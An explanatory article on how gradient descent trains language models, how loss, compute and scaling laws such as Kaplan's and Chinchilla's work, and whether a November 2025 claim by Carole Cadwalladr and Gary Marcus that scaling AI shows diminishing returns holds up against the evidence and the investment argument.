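# Gradient descent and the 2025 claim that scaling generative AI is hitting diminishing returns

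## How gradient descent trains a language model

Gradient descent is a method for finding the settings of a mathematical model that make its errors small. A computer starts from arbitrary settings, works out which small change would reduce the error fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Developers use this method to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with growing amounts of data and computing power. In November 2025 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported that a venture capitalist and a scientist doubted that still more of both would make generative AI worth its cost. Such doubts combine three questions: whether more data and computing power still improve a model's predictions, whether better predictions still make the model more capable, and whether either improvement repays the investment.

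### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives a smaller example with four candidates. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

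The model calculates the probabilities from the input text and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then multiplies these lists by tables of parameters and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The last layer produces one score for each token in the vocabulary (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 in the textbook example). The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total. Before training, the parameters are mostly random, so the predictions are more or less random too.

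Nobody has to label the training text, because the token that actually comes next is the correct answer. A good deal of knowledge helps in predicting that token. Jurafsky and Martin give examples such as "The square root of 4 is 2", where predicting the last word takes some arithmetic, and a sentence saying who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, where predicting the name takes a fact about literature.

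### Loss and perplexity

Training needs a single number for how bad the predictions are, and that number is the loss. At each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm, and flip the sign. If the text continues with "all", the prediction above costs −ln 0.44, or 0.82. A probability of 0.9 would have cost 0.11, a probability of 0.01 would have cost 4.61, and complete certainty in the right token would have cost nothing. The loss is the average over all the tokens:

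loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, the same as a random choice among ten tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

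OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. Log-perplexity is the same average of negative natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A value of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, or a geometric mean probability of 37% for the correct token. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, and the figure would be different on novels or news.

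Perplexity is an average per token, so a model that splits the same text into different pieces gets a different number. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing only models that share a tokenizer, the program that does the splitting. The text should also be new to the model. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes a program that stores every training example with its answer and responds arbitrarily to everything else. It makes no errors on its training data but is useless on anything new. Researchers hold some text back for this reason, and Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their roughly 23 billion tokens for testing.

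Even a perfect model would not reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that writers follow some phrase with "all" half the time and "the" the other half, and that nothing earlier in the text indicates which. The best possible prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, so the average loss at that position is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. This unavoidable minimum is called the irreducible loss. Nobody knows its size for real text, which OpenAI lists as a drawback of using perplexity as a measure.

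### The update rule

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one step:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves in the direction opposite to its slope, towards a lower loss. The learning rate, a small positive number, sets how far it moves. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes together, working backwards from the loss through the layers using the chain rule of calculus.

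One parameter is enough to see the rule at work. Let the loss be (*w* − 3)², which is lowest at *w* = 3 and has the slope 2(*w* − 3). Start at *w* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is 9 and the slope is −6, so the new *w* is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls to (0.6 − 3)² = 5.76. The following steps go the same way:

| Step | *w* | Loss | Slope | Fall in loss at this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
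| 0 | 0 | 9 | −6 | |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.76 | −4.8 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 3.69 | −3.84 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 2.36 | −3.07 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 0.10 | −0.64 | 0.06 |

The learning rate has to be small. With a rate of 1.1, the first step would move *w* from 0 past the minimum to 6.6, the loss would rise to 12.96, and every further step would raise it more. *Deep Learning* (Higham and Higham, 2018) explains that the slope is a good guide to the loss only close to the current point.

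A language model differs from this example mainly in having billions of parameters and a far more irregular loss. Bottou and colleagues call finding the lowest point of such a function intractable. Developers instead settle for a point low enough to be useful, and gradient methods have turned out to be good at finding one.

The other difference is the amount of data. The exact gradient is an average over every training example, so each step would require going through the whole collection. Instead, the computer computes the gradient on a small random batch, takes a step, and draws another batch. Any one step may point somewhat in the wrong direction, but the steps are right on average and take far less computation. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a training set made of ten copies of a smaller set. The exact method needs ten times as much computation to take the same step as it would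 on the smaller set, while the random method needs no more than before. Real text is also very repetitive, though it isn't made of exact copies.

Why not use one example at a time, then? Averaging over a batch makes the steps less erratic and suits hardware that multiplies large tables of numbers quickly, as Ruder (2016), in *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms*, notes. Ruder gave 50 to 256 examples as common batch sizes. By default, Kaplan and colleagues used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens per batch, and took 250,000 steps. (They mostly used Adam, a refinement of the rule that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.)

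### Slowing within a run and returns across runs

In the worked example, the loss falls by 3.24, then 2.07, then 1.33, because each step removes 36% of the remaining loss. Random batches are a second cause of slowing, which Bottou and colleagues illustrate with a simple case where each training example has its own best value of *w*. Far from the minimum, moving *w* in the same direction lowers the loss on every example, so any random batch gives a good step. Close to the minimum, the best direction differs between examples, and a step has a fair chance of going the wrong way. In their test on a collection of news stories, the random method made most of its progress within the first pass or two through the data and then slowed drastically. Smaller learning rates late in training help with this problem, and Kaplan and colleagues lowered theirs gradually to zero.

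The loss curve of a single training run flattens as the model approaches a minimum, even when training is going well. This flattening is no evidence either way about whether a larger model trained on more data would reach a lower loss.

A small change to the example separates the two. Add a constant, so that the loss is (*w* − 3)² + 2. The slopes and steps stay the same, but the loss now levels off at 2, and more steps would not lower it further. Suppose a second, larger model has the loss (*w* − 3)² + 1. Its loss levels off in the same way, but at 1. The scaling question is how much lower the final loss gets when developers start a new run with a larger model, more data and more compute. Those returns could also diminish, with each enlargement bringing a smaller improvement than the last, but only a comparison of finished runs can show whether they do.

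Kaplan and colleagues found that real training curves can be split in a similar way. For runs with plentiful data, they fitted the loss as the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the model gets larger and one that shrinks as the number of training steps grows. More steps reduce only the second term. They also found that, for a fixed amount of compute, training a very large model and stopping well before its curve went flat gave the lowest loss. On their results, a developer who trains until the curve is flat has probably chosen too small a model.

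### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes, usually in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for it. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward calculation that produces the gradient costs about twice as much, which makes four more. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is:

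*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The rule leaves out some smaller costs, such as part of the work of relating the tokens of a long text to each other, but it is close enough for most comparisons. Take Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the laboratory DeepMind, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens according to Clawdemy's *Practice*, a set of study questions on scaling. Its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need almost 19 years for that. For comparison, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). (This is the same Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

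Because the rule multiplies parameters by tokens, different training runs can use the same amount of compute. A model with half of Chinchilla's parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, would have used the same compute as Chinchilla. Doubling both Chinchilla's parameters and its tokens would have used four times as much. The phrase "more compute" doesn't specify how a developer divides it between parameters and tokens, and two runs with equal compute can end at different losses.

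### Where developers can add compute

The compute discussed so far goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Developers can also spend compute on later training. They usually train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and further updates shift the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes reasoning training as a combination of such techniques that also lets models work for longer on a problem. That longer work uses inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses to answer. The parameters no longer change, and each token takes only the two operations per parameter of the forward calculation.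 For a model of Chinchilla's size that is about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer takes a hundred times as much compute as writing 100. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning or written reasoning. Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI notes that written reasoning drastically improves capability while leaving the loss unchanged.

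### What a lower loss leaves open

Gradient descent lowers whatever error its users define. In pretraining, that error measures how poorly the model predicts text, and the text contains falsehoods and prejudices along with arithmetic and literary history. Jurafsky and Martin observe that nothing in the training procedure they describe can enforce truth. If the training texts repeatedly follow "The professor said that" with "he", a model lowers its error by associating professors with men. Reinforcement learning replaces the error with a score but has the same limitation, because its updates favour high-scoring attempts whether or not the score captures what people wanted.

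The size of a change in loss also does not measure its practical importance. OpenAI proposes perplexity as a shared measure for the industry but concedes that it does not directly correspond to any task people care about. Researchers at Google DeepMind have objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This is partly because the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a text. A solution to a mathematics problem might run to 1,000 tokens, one of which decides whether the answer is right. If the model's probability for that token drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the solution will nearly always fail where it used to succeed, but the average loss will rise by only about 0.002.

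## What Cadwalladr reported in November 2025, and the argument behind it

Cadwalladr's article in the online publication The Nerve combines two posts from her newsletter, *How to Survive the Broligarchy*, published on 16 and 17 November 2025. The article is mainly about money. She describes the AI boom as a trillion-dollar bubble that could upend the US economy if it burst, and she draws on a Bloomberg chart of the deals through which OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and other companies finance one another. She quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, and the scientist Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models.

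### Who says what in the article

McNamee talks only about finance and says nothing in the article about how a model responds to more data or compute. He believes investors have put more money into technology since 2022 than in all the years before, and he finds it "almost inconceivable that the trillion dollars will provide a reasonable rate of return". He expects the bubble to collapse suddenly but says nobody can tell when. He also attacks OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, for suggesting that the government could backstop the industry's investments. The White House's AI adviser ruled that out, as the technology analyst Evans (2025) recounts, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company had meant loan guarantees for chip factories, not for its own infrastructure.

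Marcus comes closer to the technical question. Cadwalladr paraphrases him as saying that "throwing shedloads of data at the wall" is very unlikely ever to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she explains as a machine that can reason as well as a human or better. His doubt is about whether the approach will reach AGI, and it leaves open how much the next addition of data would improve a model. When she asks him whether generative AI is a bubble, he compares it to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down, and adds that the finances "don't make any sense". He had made the same comparison that August in an interview with Fortune (2025).

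Cadwalladr makes the broadest claim herself, writing that the promised world-changing technology "isn't here yet and there's no real sign that it ever will be". She says companies have taken all the data they can find and applied computing power to it, but have so far produced only software that people can't trust not to make things up. She supports this with no measurements of models. Her complaint about invented facts also has little to do with diminishing returns, since a model could invent facts less often every year and still not be trustworthy.

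Neither the article nor the second of the two posts, Cadwalladr's *Peter Thiel Gets Out of Dodge* (2025), contains the terms "gradient descent" or "diminishing returns". The post also mentions another investor, Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the collapse of the US subprime mortgage market. Burry had bet that shares in Nvidia and the software company Palantir would fall, and then closed his fund, explaining that his estimates of what securities were worth had long differed from the market's. A year later he reported large bets against both companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse* (2026). Those are bets on share prices, and Cadwalladr doesn't quote him on how models improve.

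### Peter Thiel's Nvidia sale

Cadwalladr's main news was that Peter Thiel, co-founder of Palantir, had sold all his Nvidia shares. She called the sale the strongest signal yet that Silicon Valley knows it is in a bubble and is getting nervous.

Cadwalladr's opening sentence dates the sale of Peter Thiel's Nvidia stake to Monday 17 November, although she later writes that it came to light that day. His hedge fund, Thiel Macro, had sold its 537,742 shares between July and September, as Bloomberg Law's *Peter Thiel's Fund Sold Off Entire Nvidia Stake Last Quarter* (2025) reported. The stake would have been worth about $100 million at the end of September. The regulatory filing came out on Friday 14 November, according to LexisNexis' *Peter Thiel's fund offloaded Nvidia stake in third quarter, filing shows*. The sale was therefore at least six weeks old by that Monday, and it came before Nvidia's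 market value reached $5 trillion in October.

The fund also bought technology shares in the same quarter. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel dumped Nvidia and invested $45 million into Microsoft and Apple*, reads the trades as a possible move from the maker of AI chips to companies that sell AI to consumers. That reading has its own problem, because the fund reported no US shares at all for the next two quarters. It then came back with a larger portfolio, as HedgeCo.Net's *Thiel Macro Rebuilds an Eight-Name 13F Around Power and Amazon* (2026) and the German *Peter Thiel Depot* (2026) describe:

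| End of quarter | US-listed shares that Thiel Macro reported |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025 | $212 million, about 40% of it in Nvidia |
| September 2025 | $74 million in Apple, Microsoft and Tesla |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | None |
| June 2026 | $419 million in Amazon and seven energy companies |
| September 2026 | About $460 million, 35% of it in a fund of semiconductor shares |

One of the energy companies was Vistra, whose shares Cadwalladr had listed among those Thiel got rid of in 2025. *Peter Thiel's $85 Million Nvidia Exit Was a Bet* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the semiconductor fund gave him a small indirect stake in Nvidia again, worth about $8 million. *Peter Thiel Sold Every Utility Stock He Owned* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the fund had lost $37 million of its value by mid-November.

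These filings are weak evidence of what Thiel believes. HedgeCo.Net points out that they leave out short positions (bets on a falling price), derivatives and private holdings. A hedge fund that replaces most of its portfolio every few months may also be trading mostly on prices. Cadwalladr may still be right about Thiel's opinion of the market. According to Bove, Thiel has called AI "extremely bubbly", but he has also described it as valuable and compared it to the internet in the late 1990s.

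Nvidia's later share price also doesn't show whether larger training runs still produced better models. Phillips reports that the shares rose to a record $239.24, 28% above the highest price the fund could have got, and then fell 35%, back into the range of prices at which the fund had sold.

### Where the technical claim comes from

The technical case is older than the article. Marcus published the essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, and *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes its two central objections to scaling. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues concern how well a model predicts words, which he argued is not the same as comprehension. He also argued that these laws are only observations and might stop holding, like Moore's law, a trend in chip production that lasted for decades before arguably starting to slow. Someone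 could accept both objections and still think scaling was working as well as ever in 2022.

Two years later, in a November 2024 newsletter post titled *CONFIRMED*, Marcus wrote that large language models had already "reached a point of diminishing returns", a claim he had first made that April. As new evidence, he cited two remarks. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had said on a podcast that the industry was adding graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train models) at the same rate as before, but "we're not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it". The editor of a trade journal had written that OpenAI's forthcoming Orion model showed that improvements were slowing down.

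Both speakers were well placed to hear what was happening inside the companies, but neither remark, as Marcus quotes it, includes a loss, a test score or an amount of compute. Readers therefore can't tell how much less the companies were getting for their chips. Taken literally, Andreessen's "not at all" means that progress had stopped, while the editor's remark means only that it had slowed.

Researchers took Ilya Sutskever's statements more seriously because he had been one of the leading advocates of scaling. He co-founded OpenAI and later a rival, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2024 Reuters paraphrased him as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and quoted him as saying that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". In a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing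 power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. A year later, shortly after Cadwalladr's article, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He thought a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

Sutskever had an interest in this view, because his new company had much less money than its competitors and had better prospects if ideas mattered more than computing power. Marcus has an interest too. He has long recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and wants investors to fund it. These interests are reasons to prefer published measurements to the opinions of prominent people, though they do not make the claims false.

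By February 2025 Marcus had a more concrete example in Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said that it had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and would be the smartest AI on earth. The researcher Andrej Karpathy found that it sometimes stumbled on basic mathematics and spelling. Marcus got it to report an earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had never happened, and it mislabeled parts of a bicycle. These failures show that 15 times as much compute had not made the model reliable, but measuring how much it had improved would require comparing how often Grok 2 and Grok 3 failed on the same questions.

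That August, he told Fortune that GPT-5 was not a terrible model but was "not the quantum leap that a lot of people were led to expect". This comment has a similar limitation, because a model can fall short of expectations either because it improved little or because its maker promised too much.

### Diminishing returns, a plateau and general intelligence

People in this debate often move between three claims as if they were one. Suppose that a developer trains a series of models, each with the same amount of compute added to what the previous one had, and that the first has a loss of 2.00. The numbers below are invented, and the losses are those of finished training runs:

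| Additions of compute | Loss with steady returns | Loss with diminishing returns | Loss at a plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.625 | 1.80 |

With diminishing returns, each addition lowers the loss half as much as the one before, but the fourth still lowers it by 0.025. At a plateau, additions after the first don't lower the loss at all. A single model that improved measurably because of extra compute would refute the claim of a plateau but not the claim of diminishing returns, which already allows for improvement.

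The claim that scaling won't reach general intelligence is separate from the claim about diminishing returns, and it could be true in any of the three columns. If comprehension requires something that word prediction can't supply, as Marcus argued in 2022, a model might keep improving at prediction without ever reaching general intelligence. The claim could also be false in the column with diminishing returns, if models reach general intelligence before the gains become too small to justify the cost of further scaling.

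In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, a December 2025 post, Marcus describes his campaign as one against the idea that scaling language models would be enough for general intelligence. He argues that such models would never be reliable enough and would go on having trouble with facts, reasoning and unusual cases even when trained on more data. He repeats a concession from 2022 that scaling may be better than anything else currently available. In February 2025 he had likewise allowed that it "may be part of the solution". Both remarks are compatible with models that keep getting better, so anyone who cites him for a plateau is attributing to him a stronger claim than his argument needs.

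Andreessen, by contrast, did claim a plateau, if we take his words at face value. According to Reuters's summary, Sutskever did too, but only for pretraining. Cadwalladr's sentence about the promised technology belongs with the doubts about general intelligence. McNamee makes none of the three claims.

### The argument step by step

Put together, these statements suggest an argument that leads from the training of models to the fate of the investment. It is a reconstruction, and no single source states it in full:

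1. Each further addition of compute and data brings a smaller fall in loss.
2. Smaller falls in loss bring smaller gains in ability.
3. No other source of improvement makes up for this, and the supply of training data is running out.
4. The investment therefore cannot pay.

The economist Storm came close to making this argument in a 2025 working paper. He writes that generative AI has peaked with the current kind of language model, that returns on scaling are "diminishing rapidly", that more data centres and chips will not lead to general intelligence, and that a speculative bubble is about to burst. Marcus also moved from diminishing returns to a likely financial collapse in a single post. Both say little about how the first would lead to the second.

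The first step concerns the final losses of successive models, not the curve of a single run. Andreessen's and Marcus's remarks don't bear on it directly, because they were talking about intelligence and capabilities, which people judge by using a model or testing it. Developers also tend to multiply their compute, as xAI did with Grok 3, rather than add the same amount each time. Even if each added chip helps less than the last, the total gain could still be large when a company buys 15 times as many.

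Marcus's own objection from 2022 weakens the second step. He argued that getting better at predicting words does not amount to getting better at understanding. If he is right, the loss is a poor guide to ability, and slower improvement in the loss is poor evidence that ability is improving more slowly. Sceptics then need separate evidence about what models can do, unless they trust the loss as a measure of ability, in which case they have to count a falling loss as real progress.

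It is the third step that asks for the most, because one good alternative source of improvement would be enough to break it. The obvious candidate in late 2024 was inference compute, which people then often called test-time compute. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in a speech that scaling laws were only empirical observations and went on to present test-time compute as the next thing to scale. Marcus accepted that it would help for a while on some kinds of problems. He gave three reasons for doubting that it would rescue the industry:

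- Companies were demonstrating it on mathematics and coding, where they could generate large amounts of data and verify it. He thought that this would work badly on open-ended problems in the real world.
- Models that used it still made things up.
- They were expensive to run, and customers who paid more and still got errors would be disappointed.

The first of these is the most useful for testing the argument because it predicts where the gains should stop. A sceptic who relies on it should expect large improvements in mathematics and programming, and much smaller ones in work that nobody can check automatically. The point about made-up facts is weaker, because a method can compensate for slower pretraining without removing every error.

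The third step's claim about data depends on Sutskever's point that there is only one internet. But Sutskever didn't accept the rest of the step. He thought new research would find better things to scale, and he had founded a company on that expectation. Marcus also believes reliable AI is achievable, though by going "back to the drawing board". The argument works only if the third step means that no other source of improvement will reach the companies now spending the money before that money runs out.

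The final step does not follow from the other three alone, because it also depends on costs and revenue. If, in the column with diminishing returns, each addition of compute costs $10 billion and each fall of 0.01 in the model's loss earns $1 billion, the first addition earns $20 billion, the second $10 billion and the third $5 billion. The third loses money, so a sensible company would have stopped after the second. But all three together cost $30 billion and earn $35 billion, so the whole investment is still profitable. A fourth addition would earn $2.5 billion and make the total unprofitable. If compute cost half as much, the third would break even. Diminishing returns imply that there is a point at which to stop spending, but where it lies depends on the price of compute and on what customers will pay for a better model.

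Marcus wrote in *CONFIRMED* that the high valuations of companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft rested largely on the belief that language models would become general intelligence as they were scaled up. If investors paid for general intelligence and get something less, they can lose money even if the product is useful. He also expected every company to end up with much the same model, which would lead to price wars and keep revenue low.

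The price-war argument does not depend on the first three steps. Models could improve quickly for years while competition passed nearly all the benefit on to customers. McNamee would be right about the trillion dollars even if the sceptics were wrong about the technology. Cadwalladr compares the AI boom to the dotcom boom, which she covered as a young reporter. Many dotcom investors lost their money, but the internet kept growing.

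## What scaling laws say about returns on compute and data

The sceptical argument begins with a correct claim, that each further addition of compute and data lowers the loss by less than the one before. This follows from the same formulas that encouraged companies to scale up in the first place. Kaplan and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that their formulas were power laws and that therefore "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale".

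### Power laws and straight lines

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. The law that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute has the form

loss = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α

where *C* is the training compute, *C*₀ is a constant and the exponent α is about 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, wherever the developer starts. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. The loss drops by 11% each time, but in absolute terms the drops shrink from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26, and each costs ten times as much as the last.

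Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(loss) = α log *C*₀ − α log *C*

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On a graph where both axes are logarithmic, a power law therefore looks like steady progress. The straightness can mislead, because each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The models' shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Model size and the amount of data mattered much more. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by 5% (an exponent of 0.076) when there was plenty of data, and doubling the data lowered it by 6% (0.095) when the model was large enough. Increasing only one of the two brought poorer returns, because a small model can't learn everything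 in a large dataset and a large model overfits a small one.

### How to divide the compute

A developer with ten times the compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of the extra compute for size, with about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens. Other developers also favored size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

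Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss traced a valley, since very small models lacked capacity and very large ones saw too few tokens before the budget ran out.
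- They fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs.

All three methods had parameters and tokens growing at roughly the same rate, so that ten times the compute should buy about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a large test collection. It also answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. (A better optimizer contributed something too.)

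The formula in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. It also implies that a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher with less than a third of the compute. A large model can therefore disappoint because its developer divided the compute badly, not because compute has stopped helping.

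Why had Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer? Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which the earlier study had lowered on one fixed schedule regardless of how long a model trained. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the older setup and then changed it one step at a time. The exponent in the table is the rate at which the best model size grows with compute, so 0.5 means equal growth in parameters and tokens:

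| Training setup | Exponent for model size |
| --- | --- |
| The 2020 setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The 2020 study itself had found 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73. Its faults distorted the results for small models most. Its compute estimates left out the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary and accounts for about 10% of the compute for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted so long that small models reached their optimal amount of training before it ended. The fixed batch size of half a million tokens also left them with only a few hundred updates. The learning-rate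 schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, made little difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, studied the same disagreement mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, these make up half the total. Pearce and Song left them out of the Chinchilla formula, simulated models of the sizes used in 2020, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They therefore attributed much of the disagreement to how the 2020 study counted parameters in small models. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, counting the last layer accounted for only 0.13 of the 0.34 gap between the exponents, and the warm-up and the tuning of other settings accounted for most of the rest. Returns diminish under both laws, so neither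 explanation affects the sceptics' first step.

### The Chinchilla formula, worked through

The formula from the third method is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. The second is the penalty for a limited model, and the third is the penalty for limited data and training. The last two together make up the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove.

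Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND* becomes *C* ≈ 120*N*², so 10²⁴ operations pay for 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The two penalties are then 0.076 and 0.151, and the loss is 1.92. The same calculation for other amounts of compute gives:

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Reducible part | Fall from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
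| 10²³ | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.01 | 0.322 | |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 0.228 | 0.094 |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 0.161 | 0.066 |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 0.114 | 0.047 |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.77 | 0.081 | 0.033 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss, so each successive increase lowers the loss by less. The gain per operation shrinks much faster. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations takes ten times as much extra compute as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ and lowers the loss by less, so the average added operation lowers it by only about one-fourteenth as much. The formula still predicts no plateau, because the loss keeps falling towards 1.69 without ever reaching it.

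The table measures compute in operations, not money. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in a scaling law is best read as an abstract amount of work, which leaves out most details of how that work is done. Cheaper or more efficient hardware can therefore make the next tenfold increase in compute affordable without changing the law.

The constants above are the published ones, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found two mistakes behind them. First, the data exponent was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, as the original team later confirmed. One clue was an implausibly narrow range of uncertainty, which would have taken some 600,000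 training runs to achieve. Another was that the formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20.

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, with an accuracy of about 0.01 in the loss. Their refit is

loss = 1.82 + 482.0 / *N*^0.348 + 2085.4 / *D*^0.366

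and it does recommend about 20 tokens per parameter. It gives losses of 1.96, 1.91 and 1.88 at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Each tenfold increase now removes 34% of the reducible loss, but less of it remains: 0.063 at 10²⁶, compared with 0.114 on the original constants. The refit is thus somewhat better news for the sceptics, with smaller absolute gains at every step, though the shape is the same.

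The two versions differ most in the irreducible loss, 1.69 against 1.82. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it by extrapolating the loss curve. It also depends on the text and the tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues suggested a thought experiment that shows why the irreducible loss matters. Suppose someone appended random tokens to every training text. All losses would rise by a constant amount that no model could remove, so percentage improvements would look smaller even though the models had learned just as much. The distance from the irreducible loss would be a better measure of progress, and a small change in that distance might represent a large gain in quality.

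### What would count as failure

A company that gains less from its latest tenfold increase in compute than from the one before is seeing what scaling laws predict. Scaling would have failed in the sense of the first step only if a finished run's loss were above the curve its developer had fitted to smaller runs, by more than the forecast's uncertainty. For example, the developer would have good reason to worry if a run at 10²⁵ operations reached a loss of 1.85 and one at 10²⁶ reached 1.84 instead of the predicted 1.80.

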